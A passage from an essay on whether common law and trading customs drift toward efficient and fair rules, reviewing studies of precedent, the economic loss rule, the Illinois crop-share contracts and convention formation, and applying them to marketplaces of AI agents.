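The line fluctuates less when large changes are harder to make than small ones. In one version of the model, each judge moves the line only halfway to their preferred position, which cuts its long-run variance to a third. If the biases on the two sides balance, this also reduces the average harm from mistakes, but the line never settles at the best point.

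Distinguishing gives better results. In *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), judges must respect the existing rule but can limit it by introducing a new fact. The paper's main result, called the Cardozo theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, is that legal change is beneficial on average even when judges pursue their own agendas, because new facts make the law more precise and opposing biases tend to cancel out.

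A simplified calculation shows how a biased judge can improve the law. Suppose a leash is justified when the dog's aggressiveness and the crowding of its street, each scored from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. Suppose also that every combination of the two scores is equally common. A judge who favours victims requires a leash for any dog whose aggressiveness is at least 0.25, regardless of crowding. This rule gets 31 per cent of cases wrong, mostly by making people leash fairly calm dogs on quiet streets.

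A second judge keeps the line but adds crowding. Owners of dogs above the line now escape liability if their street is quiet enough, and owners of dogs below it become liable if their street is crowded enough. The results depend on who the second judge is and what they are allowed to do:

| What the second judge does | Cases the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Leaves the rule alone | 31% |
| Overrules it, without bias, and moves the line to 0.5 | 25% |
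| Adds crowding, with a bias toward victims or owners | 20% |
| Adds crowding, without bias | 16% |

Here, a biased judge who adds a relevant fact does more good than an unbiased judge who only moves the rule's cutoff. The same was true of the remote deliveries, where an exception to seller liability lowered the total cost and overruling it raised the cost.

Some disagreement between judges is useful in this model. A judge who is happy with a precedent has little reason to refine it, but one who mildly disagrees with it can bring in a fact that everyone had overlooked.

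Distinguishing still rarely makes the law fully efficient. Biased judges put the new lines in the wrong places, and an early line continues to shape the rule after later judges add to it. In the example, even an unbiased second judge gets 16 per cent of cases wrong, partly because the first judge's line is still there. Distinguishing also improves the law only if the new fact is relevant. A judge who distinguishes cases by the colour of the dog makes the law more complicated without making it more accurate. Gennaioli and Shleifer don't model how judges choose between distinguishing and overruling, so a judge determined to favour one side might still prefer to overrule.

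### Predictability or correction

Depoorter and Rubin describe several theories of why judges follow precedent (*stare decisis*) when nobody can force them to, and in two of them the motive doesn't depend on whether the precedent is good. In O'Hara's theory, judges respect one another's precedents because colleagues would otherwise ignore theirs. In Whitman's, a judge gains reputation if the next judge upholds a decision and loses it if the next judge doesn't. If most judges agree on a rule, even those who dislike it will follow it for fear that their own alternative won't last, and the law converges on that rule. If opinion is more evenly divided, the law swings back and forth.

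Precedent can nevertheless make the first ruling better by making careful investigation worthwhile. Suppose a wrong ruling wastes 3 per deal, and an investigation costs 30 but cuts the chance of error from 30 to 10 per cent. If the ruling governs only one deal, the investigation reduces expected waste by just 0.6. If it governs 100 deals, the reduction is 60. With binding precedent, the expected cost over 100 deals is therefore 60, made up of 30 for the investigation and 30 for waste. Without it, arbitrators never investigate, and the expected waste is 90. But even with an investigation, the first ruling is wrong one time in ten, and binding precedent then extends the mistake to all 100 deals.

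A bad rule that everyone can rely on can also be better than one that might change before the dispute. Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that people always know the current rule and act on it, so their model leaves out the cost of guessing. Suppose that preventing lateness costs the seller 6, keeping spares costs the buyer 8, and the loss is still 10. The total cost is 6 if everyone knows that the seller is liable, and 8 if everyone knows that the buyer bears the loss. But if both sides expect the arbitrator to toss a coin, each expects to bear only 5, so neither takes precautions and the total cost is 10.

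However, *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that precedent makes it harder to adapt to new conditions and may also make those conditions harder to notice. A judge who sees nothing new in a case can cite the old ruling without asking whether it still makes sense.

Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing *stare decisis* where they expect path dependence to be especially costly. Whether overruling a bad rule is worthwhile depends on how much the rule wastes, how long it would otherwise last and how much people rely on it. If leaving the loss with buyers wastes 3 per deal, and traders would have to spend 200 on rewriting their contracts, overruling that rule recovers the expense after 67 deals. If rising carrier prices are likely to make it the better rule before then, keeping it is cheaper.

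## Did the common law in fact become efficient?

Disputes might improve the law, but precedent might also preserve its mistakes. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is stronger, because that depends on how often people challenge bad rules and how judges respond. Few researchers have tested the theories against a large set of real decisions. The most careful test found that the law didn't converge on any rule, including the efficient one.

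### One rule in 461 decisions

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) followed one rule through 461 construction disputes that American state appeals courts decided between 1970 and 2005. Posner had proposed the efficiency hypothesis, and Shleifer had co-written the model in which distinguishing improves the law, so neither had an obvious reason to look for a negative result.

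The economic loss rule stops people from suing in tort over purely financial losses. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of reinstalling them, but can sue if the rain also ruins the furniture. The owner may have a contract claim either way. The rule is probably efficient in construction because the parties can write their own terms and know their business better than a judge does. In all but 11 of the disputes, the two sides had a contract or could have made one.

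It is less clear whether the efficient rule should have exceptions. Niblett and colleagues therefore tested for convergence on both a strict version with no exceptions and a milder version with the exceptions that most states recognise, such as fraud. All exceptions should have become rarer if the law was converging on the strict version, but only idiosyncratic ones if it was converging on the milder version. They called an exception idiosyncratic if other courts had rejected it in similar cases. Colorado, for example, lets homeowners sue builders in tort over purely financial losses, while neighbouring Utah does not. They read each opinion and recorded the main exception the court applied, if any.

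| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

For about twenty years the law seemed to be converging. Both kinds of exception became less common, and by the mid-1990s courts were making idiosyncratic ones in only about 10 per cent of cases. Then idiosyncratic exceptions became more common again. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. They found no change in the construction industry that could explain the reversal. New legal arguments don't explain it either, because courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. In 1999, for instance, Florida's Supreme Court let a home buyer sue an engineer for failing to find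 structural defects, although earlier Florida decisions had recognised no such duty.

The reversal rests on only 57 idiosyncratic exceptions over the whole period, and their rise after 1994 is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Splitting the data at the apparent turning point also makes a reversal easier to find. There is stronger evidence that exceptions of all kinds fell and then rose, but part of that rise came from plaintiffs who switched to claims that courts were more willing to hear, such as fraud.

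Appeals are also a biased sample of disputes. Niblett and colleagues reply that they read the rule from each opinion rather than inferring it from who won. This avoids the problem with win rates, but states where the law is settled may still produce fewer appeals. The remaining cases could then make courts look more divided than they are. This bias can't fully explain the division, because four of the five largest states made at least one idiosyncratic exception in the last six years of the sample.

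### When courts departed from the rule

Courts with more experience of the rule made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions. Courts in the five states with the most cases made them in 7 per cent of decisions, compared with 17 per cent in all other states. These exceptions were also more common in a state's first ten decisions than in its later ones. But experienced courts still differed in how freely they made exceptions of any kind. New York's courts made one in 16 per cent of cases and California's in 53 per cent. Niblett and colleagues couldn't explain the differences between states by region, economic growth, the way states choose judges or the judges' politics.

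The rate of idiosyncratic exceptions also varied with the strength of the parties. Courts made them in 18 per cent of cases when a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, and in 7 per cent when both sides were strong. Niblett and colleagues see this as mild evidence that judges sympathise with weaker parties, the opposite of the bias Galanter expected. Sympathy can't explain why the rate was also 18 per cent when strong plaintiffs sued weak defendants, but there were only 34 such cases.

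Guidance from the US Supreme Court had little lasting effect. In 1986 the Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a maritime case, but state courts were free to ignore the decision. Plaintiffs lost 76 per cent of the later cases that cited it and 63 per cent of those that didn't. However, judges who had already decided against a plaintiff may have cited it for support, and citations became less common after the early 1990s.

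According to Niblett and colleagues, the law didn't converge mainly because courts kept distinguishing earlier cases. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, when a court distinguishes a case, everyone in the jurisdiction shares the refined rule. But in construction law, each state added its own exceptions, and other states rejected many of them.

### Land that owners couldn't sell

*Evolution of Rules in a Common Law System* (Stake, 2005) gives an example that supports selective litigation. The fee tail was a form of ownership that kept land in a family by passing it from each holder to their descendants. Suppose a field is worth 100 to the family as farmland and 180 to a builder. If the holder can free the land from the fee tail through a lawsuit that costs 20, selling it brings a net gain of 60. If the builder would pay only 105, the lawsuit isn't worth bringing. Courts therefore mostly hear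 about the most wasteful restrictions, which gives judges opportunities to remove the underlying rule.

Stake expects this effect to be stronger in property law than in accident law. One likely reason is that a landholder who wins keeps the whole gain, while an accident victim who wins a better rule shares the benefit with strangers.

Stake chose the fee tail because it fits the theory, so this single example is much weaker evidence than a sample of cases. In a published reply, *Evolutionary Theories of Common Law Efficiency*, Hirsch (2005) points out that the fee tail was very popular. Landowners seem to have enjoyed controlling their property after death and preserving the family name. Whether the fee tail was inefficient depends partly on how much weight those wishes get relative to the interests of descendants who would rather sell.

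Legislatures also shaped the fee tail at various times, so courts were only partly responsible for its decline. Legislatures have since made it easier to tie up wealth again. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) describes how many American states abolished the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limited how long people could control property after death. This contributed to the rapid growth of trusts that can last forever and avoid tax. Modern trustees can usually sell individual pieces of land, so these trusts may waste less land than the fee tail did, but other taxpayers bear part of their cost.

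Hirsch also doubts that litigation improves rules in general. A litigant can spend money arguing for a better rule or proving the facts of the case. A better rule would help everyone in the same position, but proving the facts helps only the litigant, so litigants have reason to concentrate on the facts. They may get a good result in their own case without improving the law.

A state's top court also chooses most of its cases and avoids repetition. Suppose lower courts hear twenty challenges to a bad rule and ten to a good one, but the top court takes one case about each. The bad rule then faces no more challenges than the good one in the only court that can overrule either.

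Psychology also makes lawsuits less predictable. People overvalue rights they already have, are too optimistic about their own cases, and keep fighting because they have already spent so much. Hirsch thinks this random behaviour may slow the drift toward efficiency but won't stop it, though the effect could be larger. If irrational lawsuits add 30 percentage points to both yearly challenge rates in the earlier two-rule model with random deciders, the bad rule's rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent and the good rule's from 10 to 40. The good rule is then in force 56 per cent of the time instead of 67, however long the process runs.

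### Why antitrust law improved

Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and agreements that reduce competition, is the clearest case in which judges are said to have made the law more efficient. Its main American statute, the Sherman Act, is so general that judges have had to work out most of the rules. Sokol (2019), in *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law*, argues that these rules became more efficient after the 1970s while most other judge-made law did not.

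In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Supreme Court gave antitrust law several goals. In 1962, for example, it accepted that protecting small local businesses might mean higher prices. It also treated many common business practices as automatically illegal. The Court changed course in 1977 in *Sylvania*, a case about a manufacturer's limits on where its dealers could sell. It told judges to examine the economic effects of such limits instead of banning them outright. Over the next thirty years, it replaced one automatic ban after another with this kind of inquiry.

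Sokol credits a single goal (roughly, consumer welfare), a top court whose decisions bind all others, broad agreement among academics, and a legislature that made no major changes after 1950. Accident law has none of the first three. Fifty state supreme courts make it, and scholars disagree about whether it should reduce costs or protect rights. Bankruptcy law has to protect both jobs and creditors, and Congress has rewritten much of patent law.

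This history counts against the theory that litigants improve the law by themselves. Businesses brought antitrust cases for decades while the rules got worse, and Sokol finds it implausible that repeat litigants then suddenly pushed the same courts toward better ones. Posner's original explanation, that judges themselves pursue efficiency, seems to fit the change better, but the judges first needed economists to tell them which rules were efficient.

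Several of Sokol's conditions were present together, so one field can't show which mattered most. A single top court isn't enough to produce efficient rules, because the same Supreme Court had made the inefficient ones. Sokol also judges efficiency mainly by whether decisions agree with economic thinking, and does not measure what happened to prices or output.

Consumer welfare isn't quite the same as efficiency either. A merger that gains the companies 10 and costs their customers 4 is efficient, but a court that considers only consumers would block it. By Sokol's account, antitrust courts have also stopped considering how gains are divided between rich and poor, so even if antitrust law became more efficient, it didn't necessarily become fairer. A ban on price-fixing helps low-income families who buy school milk and wealthy people who deal with Christie's and Sotheby's, and courts treat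 the two cases alike.

Sokol's preference for one top court conflicts with Zywicki's view that competition between courts kept the early common law efficient. *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (Klerman, 2007) gives a historical reason to side with Sokol. For most of English legal history, several courts could hear the same kinds of case, and judges received a fee for each case they heard. Klerman argues that because plaintiffs chose the court, courts competed by making the law more favourable to plaintiffs. Competition should work better when both sides choose a court before they know which of them will sue. If a marketplace for AI agents let whoever complained pick the arbitrator, its rules would probably come to favour complainants in the same way.

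### Do common law countries grow faster?

Other research compares countries. Sokol cites Mahoney's *The Common Law and Economic Growth* (2001) and La Porta and co-authors' *The Quality of Government* (1999) for the broader claim that the common law is associated with economic growth.

Even if common law countries grow faster, their individual rules need not be efficient. The growth may come from other effects of British rule, which shaped trade, language and politics in many of these countries as well as their courts. The common law might also help growth because independent judges protect property from the government, but those judges could still apply wasteful rules about late deliveries. And a waste of 3 per delivery is too small to show up in national growth figures.

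Common law rules vary from place to place. Garoupa and Gómez Ligüerre write that even the thirteen American colonies developed different legal systems, with Massachusetts relying heavily on written codes. A comparison between common law countries and others averages over these differences, so it can't show which rules helped.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

A direct test would measure the total cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits under different rules. None of the historical studies above does this. Niblett and colleagues measured how much courts agreed on the economic loss rule, and nobody knows whether buildings cost less in states that applied it strictly.

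Without cost data, scholars can find an efficiency argument for almost any rule. Niblett and colleagues count a builder's right to sue the owner's architect in tort as a generally recognised exception to the economic loss rule, and suggest that it is efficient because it saves the builder and architect from writing a separate contract. SCOTXblog's *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement* reports that the Texas Supreme Court refused to allow such claims by general contractors, partly because clear rules let businesses plan with more confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them would require knowing how much the extra contracts and the uncertainty cost.

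A defender of the hypothesis can also say that apparently contradictory decisions are all efficient because judges know facts that researchers don't. Niblett and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but note that at least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9 per cent of those with recognised ones. If hidden facts justified the idiosyncratic exceptions, the judges who heard those cases should have agreed on them more readily.

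The definition of efficiency can change too. Fagan and Khan (2024), in *Common Law Efficiency When Joinder and Class Actions Fail as Aggregation Devices*, consider rules that are efficient for the two parties but not for other people the rules affect. People keep litigating these rules, which looks like evidence against the hypothesis. In their model, only rules that are efficient for everyone they affect, including people outside the case, are stable. Counting outsiders is right in principle, as the fumes from the delivery trucks showed. But a researcher who decides whom to count only after seeing which rules survived can make almost any result fit the hypothesis.

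Statutes and social change make the history harder to interpret. When a legislature replaces a bad rule, nobody can observe whether courts would have replaced it later. If technology changes which rule is efficient every twenty years, courts that need forty years to find it may always be behind, even if they are moving in the right direction.

In 1982, Rubin proposed a more useful test, which compares fields of law where both sides have a lasting interest in the rules with fields where only one side does. He argued that the law is efficient roughly where the theory of selective litigation predicts. This prediction is better than a general claim that the common law is efficient because it could be wrong, but testing it properly still requires someone to measure efficiency without knowing which fields the theory favours.

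### What AI agents might share with the successes

The evidence is fairly strong against the claim that judge-made law reliably converges on efficient rules. It bears less on the modest claim that selective litigation makes good rules more common. Courts followed the economic loss rule with its recognised exceptions in 88 per cent of the construction cases, which is consistent with the lasting mixture of mostly good rules and some bad ones that Cooter and Kornhauser's model predicts. But judges could have produced the same mixture simply because they found the rule sensible.

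A system of AI agents could have much more of the experience that seemed to help state courts. American appeals courts took 35 years to produce 461 construction decisions, and a busy marketplace might produce as many similar disputes in a day. But a new system's first decisions may be its most idiosyncratic, as the states' were, and later agents may copy them before the arbitrators have gained that experience.

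An operator could also reproduce the conditions that Sokol credits in antitrust by giving every arbitrator the same goal and letting one body settle disagreements between them. Sokol compares this arrangement to the Linux operating system. Anyone can help to write Linux, but its founder, Linus Torvalds, and his deputies approve every change to the core. Unix, an older system without such control, split into incompatible versions. Central control would stop agents from developing many versions of a rule, but if the central body chose a bad rule, every agent would follow it.

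Outside expertise may be the easiest advantage to improve on. Antitrust judges relied on economists' theories about which practices were harmful, while an operator with full logs could measure what late deliveries cost under each rule. These measurements would improve the rules only if arbitrators were free to act on them. In antitrust, the Supreme Court has said it feels relatively free to revise precedents as economic understanding changes, which it does not say about most other precedents.

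## Do bargaining customs become fair and efficient without a judge?

Traders come to expect the terms they have seen others agree to, even when no deal reaches a court or an arbitrator. Selective litigation can't improve these customs because nobody litigates them, so any pressure toward good terms has to come from the deals themselves.

### How a custom forms from a few past deals

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a group can settle on a custom even if its members know little about one another and don't plan ahead. Suppose there are two possible clauses on late delivery. One makes the seller liable, and the other leaves the loss with the buyer. In each round, a buyer and a seller each name a clause. They trade only if they name the same one.

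Before choosing, each trader looks at a random sample of recent deals and counts how often the other side asked for each clause. The trader assumes the new partner will behave like those in the sample and picks the clause with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally a trader does something else, by mistake or as an experiment. The new choices then enter the record, and the oldest drop out.

If nobody ever made a mistake, the first clause to fill the record would last forever, because every sample would show it and a trader who named the other clause would lose the deal. With mistakes, no custom is permanent. If enough mistakes happen close together, some traders will see samples in which the other clause looks better, and they will switch to it. Their choices then enter the record, and other traders follow them.

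Some customs are much easier to dislodge in this way than others. A custom is stochastically stable if a population follows it almost all the time in the long run, when mistakes are rare but never stop. To find the stable custom, we count the mistakes needed to dislodge each one.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a deal is worth 5 to each side if the seller is liable, 4 to each side if the buyer bears the loss, and nothing if their terms don't match. When seller liability is the custom, a trader whose sample contains a share *q* of errors expects 5(1 − *q*) from seller liability and 4*q* from buyer liability. These are equal when *q* is 5/9. When buyer liability is the custom, the same calculation gives 4/9.

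With nine deals in the sample, it therefore takes five errors to dislodge the better custom and four to dislodge the worse one. If traders err 5 per cent of the time, a sample of nine contains at least four errors about 19 times as often as it contains at least five. If they err 1 per cent of the time, it does so about 100 times as often. The better custom therefore prevails most of the time, although nobody set out to improve anything.

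This depends on how many deals each agent reads. If each agent reads five, two errors dislodge neither custom and three are enough to dislodge either, so the better clause loses its advantage. In a related working paper, *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) says his conclusions also hold for traders with partial information when their samples are large.

But large samples make every custom extremely persistent. If each agent reads 90 deals, leaving the worse custom takes 40 errors in one sample. With a 5 per cent error rate, fewer than one sample in 10²⁷ would contain that many, so a market with a million deals a day would probably keep the worse clause for longer than the universe has existed. AI agents that read thousands of past deals would be very good at identifying the current custom, so they would hardly ever abandon it.

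### When the safe custom beats the better one

Traders can also settle on the worse custom. Suppose a buyer and a seller can work to a shared production schedule, worth 5 to each, or use ordinary orders, worth 4 to each. If they prepare for different arrangements, the one who prepared for ordinary orders still gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

| Trader's own choice | Partner chooses shared schedule | Partner chooses ordinary orders |
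|---|---|---|
| Shared schedule | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary orders | 3 | 4 |

Suppose shared schedules are the custom, but a share *q* of the sample chose ordinary orders. A shared schedule is then worth 5(1 − *q*) and ordinary orders are worth 3 + *q*, which are equal when *q* is one third. Errors in one third of the sample are therefore enough to end the custom of shared schedules, while ending the custom of ordinary orders takes errors in two thirds. In a sample of nine deals, that means three errors for shared schedules and six for ordinary orders, so ordinary orders prevail in the long run, even though they waste 2 on every deal.

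Economists call ordinary orders the *risk-dominant* choice because they have a higher expected payoff for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either (3.5 against 2.5). Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached the same result with a somewhat different model, in which the more successful choice spreads and random changes keep disturbing it. When safety and efficiency conflict in a game like this one, the safer choice becomes the custom. The game with the two lateness clauses had no such conflict because the better clause was also the safer one.

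The way traders learn can reverse this. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys models in which people copy successful choices instead of working out a best reply. Suppose 100 traders pair up at random in each round, and everyone then copies whichever choice earned more on average. If ordinary orders are the custom and two traders who try a shared schedule happen to meet, they earn 5 each while everyone else earns 4, so all the others copy them. To end the custom of shared schedules, at least 29 traders would have to choose ordinary orders by mistake in the same round.

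This is a reason to record what deals were worth to the parties as well as their terms. But agents might then also imitate deals that went well by luck, and sellers' agents might imitate whatever earned the most at buyers' expense.

Letting people choose their partners can also help. In some models that Weidenholzer reviews, people move to places where the better custom prevails, and the other places empty out. If some people can't move, both customs may survive.

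The results also depend on the pattern of errors. Suppose traders experiment more when unhappy, so that they deviate 10 per cent of the time under ordinary orders and 1 per cent of the time under shared schedules. Six errors in nine deals under ordinary orders are then about as likely as three under shared schedules, and the advantage of the safe custom almost disappears. Nobody has measured how error rates among commercial AI agents vary with the terms they get.

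### Who deals with whom

If any trader can meet any other, a large market may take an impractically long time to reach its stable custom. In a market of 1,000 traders who respond to the whole market's behaviour, about 333 would have to try ordinary orders at roughly the same time to end the custom of shared schedules. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines behaviour in large populations of this kind.

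Fewer errors can change the custom when traders deal with only a few others. Suppose the 1,000 traders form a ring and each deals only with the two next to it. If two neighbours switch to ordinary orders, the trader on either side of them now has half its partners using ordinary orders. Half is more than a third, so it switches too, and the change spreads around the ring. Two errors can be enough, instead of 333, however large the ring is.

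Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found a similar contrast in a model of how innovations spread. Convergence was slow on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast on poorly connected ones where links are mostly local. An online marketplace where every agent can deal with every other is closer to a well-connected network, so its early customs could last a long time. Splitting it into small groups would speed up change, but in the example the change is for the worse.

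The calculations also assume that errors are mostly independent. Young allows for groups of people who change their minds together, such as after a speech or a news story, and finds that his conclusions hold if each group is a small fraction of the population. AI agents could easily break this condition. If 60 per cent of them run on one company's model, a single update could make all of those agents start asking for a different clause, and a shift that large is enough to overturn either lateness custom. In the long run, the market would then follow the company's choices, regardless of which clause was worth more to the traders.

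A committed minority of 20 to 30 per cent can overturn a convention, according to estimates cited by Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. In their own simulations, ordinary agents followed the majority of their neighbours, while a few "influencers" moved around the network and never changed their behaviour. In many settings, every agent eventually adopted the influencers' convention. It spread faster when the influencers moved more, and agents' memory also affected the speed. Committed minorities have also tipped conventions in experiments with populations of language models.

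The minority's convention can spread this way even if it is no better than the one it replaces. A seller that controlled a quarter of the agents in a market might change the custom by programming them to insist on its preferred clause, if it could afford to lose some deals in the meantime.

### Why very uneven terms are easier to dislodge

The two games so far give both sides equal payoffs. *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) considers contracts that may favour one side, and finds that the process tends to select efficient ones with fairly even payoffs.

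His 1996 paper illustrates this with property in marriage. If husbands own everything, the husband gets 5 and the wife gets 1. If wives own everything, the wife gets 5 and the husband gets 1. If couples own their property jointly, each spouse gets 3. Couples who can't agree on an arrangement don't marry and get nothing.

When husbands own everything, a woman gets 1 from the customary arrangement and would get 3 from joint ownership. She does at least as well by insisting on joint ownership once a quarter of the men in her sample have proposed it, because 3 × ¼ equals 1 × ¾. When joint ownership is the custom, three eighths of one sex would have to offer the other sole ownership before anyone would accept. People who get little from a custom have little to lose by trying something else, so it takes fewer errors to make them switch. In this example, joint ownership is stochastically stable.

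Young calls an arrangement efficient if no other available arrangement would make everybody better off. An efficient arrangement in this sense need not produce the largest total gain. Suppose managing property together is so troublesome that joint ownership gives each spouse only 2.3. The total is then 4.6, compared with 6 when one spouse owns everything, yet joint ownership is still the stable custom. The process therefore leads to a more even division of a total that is almost a quarter smaller.

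Young's standard of fairness compares what each side gets with the most it could get under any available contract. A stable contract makes this proportion roughly as high as possible for the side whose proportion is lower. The exact division depends on the bargaining rules. If the two demands have to match exactly, each side ends up with about the same proportion of its maximum. If both sides get what they asked for whenever the demands add up to no more than the total, the stable division is close to the one that maximises the product of their gains. Neither rule leads to an extreme division.

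In the marriage example, women abandon the unequal custom only after enough men have proposed joint ownership by mistake. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) object in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that in history, the people who do badly under a custom usually defy it on purpose, as black passengers did when they refused to give up their bus seats in the segregated American South.

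If people deviate only toward terms their own side prefers, the size of each group matters. Suppose a market has 100 sellers and 1,000 buyers. The existing custom gives sellers 4 and buyers 1, while a fairer one would give each side 3. Sellers will accept the fairer terms once four sevenths of buyers refuse anything else, so 572 buyers have to hold out at the same time. If the fairer terms were the custom, only 75 sellers, three quarters of the group, would have to insist on the old terms to overturn it.

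At any given rate of defiance, 75 sellers out of 100 are far more likely to act together by chance than 572 buyers out of 1,000. The unequal custom is therefore stochastically stable, even though it wastes 1 per deal. In this example, it becomes stochastically stable once there are about 1.3 buyers per seller. Hwang and colleagues show that the general result also holds when most dealings are local.

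They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary that supports their view of how people deviate. Participants departed from their best reply 2.25 per cent of the time when that reply was also their group's preferred choice, and 20.85 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

For AI agents, the outcome therefore depends largely on why they deviate. A model that misreads a contract may err in either direction, as in Young's theory. An agent told to get a better deal will mostly try terms that help its principal, as in the theory of Hwang and colleagues. Buyers' agents could remove the disadvantage of their numbers by agreeing to refuse the old terms together, since 572 refusals would then require one joint decision instead of a very unlikely coincidence.

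### How a meaningless label can decide who gets more

Unequal customs can also form between groups that differ only in a label. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates pairs of agents dividing a pie. Each agent asks for 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Both get what they asked for if the demands total no more than 100 per cent, and nothing otherwise. Agents remember their recent opponents' demands and usually choose the best reply to them.

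When the agents all looked alike, they often learned to ask for half. But some populations got stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where some agents asked for 70 per cent of the pie and others for 30. Pairs that both asked for 70 got nothing, and pairs that both asked for 30 left part of it unclaimed. The average agent got about a quarter of the pie, half of what an even split would have given it. Ten agents that each remembered 13 encounters and chose at random 10 per cent of the time took more than 100,000 rounds on average to escape this state.

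Axtell and colleagues then labelled half of 100 agents "dark" and half "light". The agents were otherwise identical, but they could now remember how each type had behaved. In one run, after 225 rounds, agents of the same type mostly divided the pie equally, but when the types met, dark agents took 70 and light agents accepted 30. Given what each side expected, neither could do better by changing its behavior alone. In another run, dark agents dominated the light ones and shared equally among themselves, while the light agents fought one another.

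Equal division is still the stochastically stable outcome. Suppose an agent remembers 20 encounters with the other type. A dark agent used to taking 70 should settle for half once light agents have demanded half in six of those encounters. An agent used to equal division has no reason to accept 30 until the other type has demanded 70 in eight of them. But this difference matters only in the very long run. Even with ten agents of each type and a memory of ten encounters, moves from the unequal custom to equal division were so rare that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to study their timing.

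Among AI agents, the label might be the company that made the model or the country of its principal. A custom based on the label could start from a real difference. Alibaba's strongest model was a weak seller in Liang and Xu's experiment, and agents that learned this might keep demanding most of the gains from every Alibaba seller even after an update made the model tougher. Hiding the label would help, unless agents could recognise a model from its writing style.

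Smaller groups may be especially disadvantaged. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner) and *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explain this by how often the groups meet. If a tenth of agents are light, the rest are dark, and everyone meets at random, light agents deal with dark ones nine times out of ten, while dark agents deal with light ones only one time in ten. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority much faster than the majority learns to deal with the minority.

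Suppose many agents of both types start by demanding 70. Light agents often meet dark agents who demand 70, so they soon learn to ask for 30. By the time dark agents have met enough light agents to learn from them, the light agents already ask for 30, so demanding 70 works. Bruner stresses that this requires neither prejudice nor a difference in ability. O'Connor finds that risk aversion strengthens the effect.

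Fast learning can also help the minority. If most agents started by asking for 30, the minority would be the first to learn that it could demand 70. O'Connor calls this reverse case the cultural Red Queen, although her chapter *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King* describes smaller groups as frequently disadvantaged by their size.

A shared case record might weaken both effects. An agent that reads about everyone's deals can learn how the other type behaves without meeting it often, so both groups could learn at the same speed. O'Connor is less optimistic about leaving inequality to the learning process. In an interview with Nautilus, she recommended explicit social rules that stop it from mattering.

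### Halves and thirds in Illinois

Custom strongly influences even well-informed traders with a lot of money at stake. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examined 935 contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. In each, a tenant worked the land and paid the owner with a share of the crop. The farms were modern businesses, and some tenants farmed more than 1,000 acres with their own expensive machinery.

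The tenant's share could have been any percentage, but nearly all the contracts used one of three:

| Tenant's share | Northern Illinois | Southern Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| Three fifths | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| Two thirds | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Soil in the south is poorer on average, so it makes sense that tenants there get a larger share. But soil also varies within each region, and the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst. Standard theory predicts that landlords with better soil would offer tenants a smaller share, yet nearly all landlords in the north offered half.

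Young and Burke considered several less visible ways in which the market might have been adjusting. Other contract terms varied little, so they could have made up little of the difference. Tenants nearly always supplied the machinery, and most northern-style contracts that split the crop equally also split the cost of fertiliser and seed equally. Output didn't rise faster with soil quality than it would have under standard farming methods, as it might have if better tenants had moved to better land. Local wages couldn't explain the larger shares in the south, because wages there were lower.

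They explain the pattern with a version of Young's model in which landlords care about income but also prefer the terms their neighbours use. In a simulated state with three grades of soil, landlords who cared only about income gave tenants 40, 50 or 60 per cent, depending on the soil. When they also cared somewhat about conformity, most northern farms settled on 50 per cent and most southern ones on 60. Giving conformity more weight made each region more uniform but didn't merge the two customs, because only farms near the border have neighbours who use different terms.

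The survey covers only one date, so it doesn't show how the customs arose. Young and Burke also couldn't test the neighbour effect directly, because they knew only which county each farm was in. The survey is still good evidence that competition can leave a custom in place for a long time without making it fit individual cases.

The Illinois customs probably redistribute more than they waste. In the simulated north, a landlord whose land yields 85 could keep 51 by offering the tenant 40 per cent, but keeps only 42.5 under the customary equal split, and the difference of 8.5 goes to the tenant. The equal split is also less fair than it looks, because a tenant on that land earns 42.5 while one who does the same work on land that yields 70 earns 35.

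AI agents could calculate a separate share for every farm with almost no effort. People settle on simple fractions partly because they are an easy place to stop haggling. The agents would remove that reason, but they wouldn't necessarily change what landlords and tenants consider a proper offer.

### Ranchers, whalers and close-knit groups

The American legal scholar Robert Ellickson was more hopeful about custom. In *Order Without Law* (1991), he studied disputes over stray cattle in Shasta County, California, a real version of Coase's example. The law on who pays for the damage differed between parts of the county. He found that neighbours mostly ignored it and followed a norm that owners are responsible for their animals. They kept rough mental accounts of favours and damage, and used gossip against people who didn't do their part.

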